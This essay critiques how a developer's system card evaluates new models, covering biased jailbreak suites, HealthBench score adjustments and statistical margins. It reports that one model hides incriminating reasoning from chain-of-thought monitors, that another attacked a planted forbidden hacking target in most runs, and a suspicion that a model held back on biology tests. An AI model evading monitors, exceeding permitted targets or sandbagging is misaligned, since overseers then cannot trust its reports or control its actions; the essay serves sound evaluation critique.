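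Other comparisons in the card are biased in favour of the new model. OpenAI built its test of difficult conversations from cases that its existing models handled badly, and generated its fixed set of jailbreaks with programs told to attack past GPT models. It says it therefore expects GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower on those jailbreaks. If two equally safe models each failed on a different 2% of prompts, a suite made from the first model's failures would make the second look almost perfect. Such a suite can show that the developer has fixed known weaknesses, but not that the new model has fewer weaknesses overall. Tests with attackers that adjust to each model's answers have less of this bias, and Astra also did better than earlier models on those.

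The grader may also favour Astra. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The grader assigned these flags by judging the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 42% of Astra's, Astra would receive 53% fewer flags even if the two models behaved identically.

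The real effect is probably much smaller. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. Astra also did better than Sol on tests that look at actions. In one, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Labelling a sample of each model's coding runs from the actions alone could settle the question.

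Some of the card's figures are hard to interpret without the number of runs. In the simulated workplaces, the rate of service disruption was 0.8% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra. If the table were based on 350 runs of each model, Astra's zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%, so it wouldn't show that Astra was safer on this measure. With added instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra's rate was 0.3%, which would be one run in 350. OpenAI also reports a decline on hateful requests that combine text and images, which it calls "not statistically significant" without giving a margin.

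Whether the health score rose or fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the scoring rule. HealthBench grades medical answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them, so OpenAI deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. The raw score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, but the adjusted score rose from 56.5 to 57.0 because Sol's answers were shorter. The adjustment is reasonable, and OpenAI had made it in other recent cards. But because an adjustment like this can turn a decline into an improvement, a developer who uses one in a gate has to decide on it before seeing the results.

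OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September, 19 days after the launch, because it had misconfigured the tests. The premise that the developer ran the procedure as stated was therefore false. The card's dated change log at least lets readers see that the figures changed.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The launch announcement also gave each score as the highest across effort settings, where effort is how much reasoning the model does. If five settings had the same true score and each measurement had a standard error of 1 point, the highest of the five would be about 1.2 points too high on average. A maximum may be acceptable for advertising what a model can do, but a safety gate needs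 the scores at the settings users will get.

### Guidance from NIST and the EU

The jailbreak intervals in the Astra card cover only the kinds of attack that OpenAI's programs generated, so NIST's distinction between a benchmark's fixed questions and the wider population of questions applies to them too. OpenAI partly allows for this by taking half the prompts from an attack program it did not use in training.

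The EU Code of Practice relies on capability scores to compare models when judging whether one is "similarly safe or safer", and those scores can depend on who does the testing. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's own biology tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. A company could use the first result alone to argue that the new model was no more capable of causing biological harm, but the second result would contradict that. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but the evidence for this is indirect. A company that cites a fall in capability to claim that a model is similarly safe should first rule out that the model was holding back.
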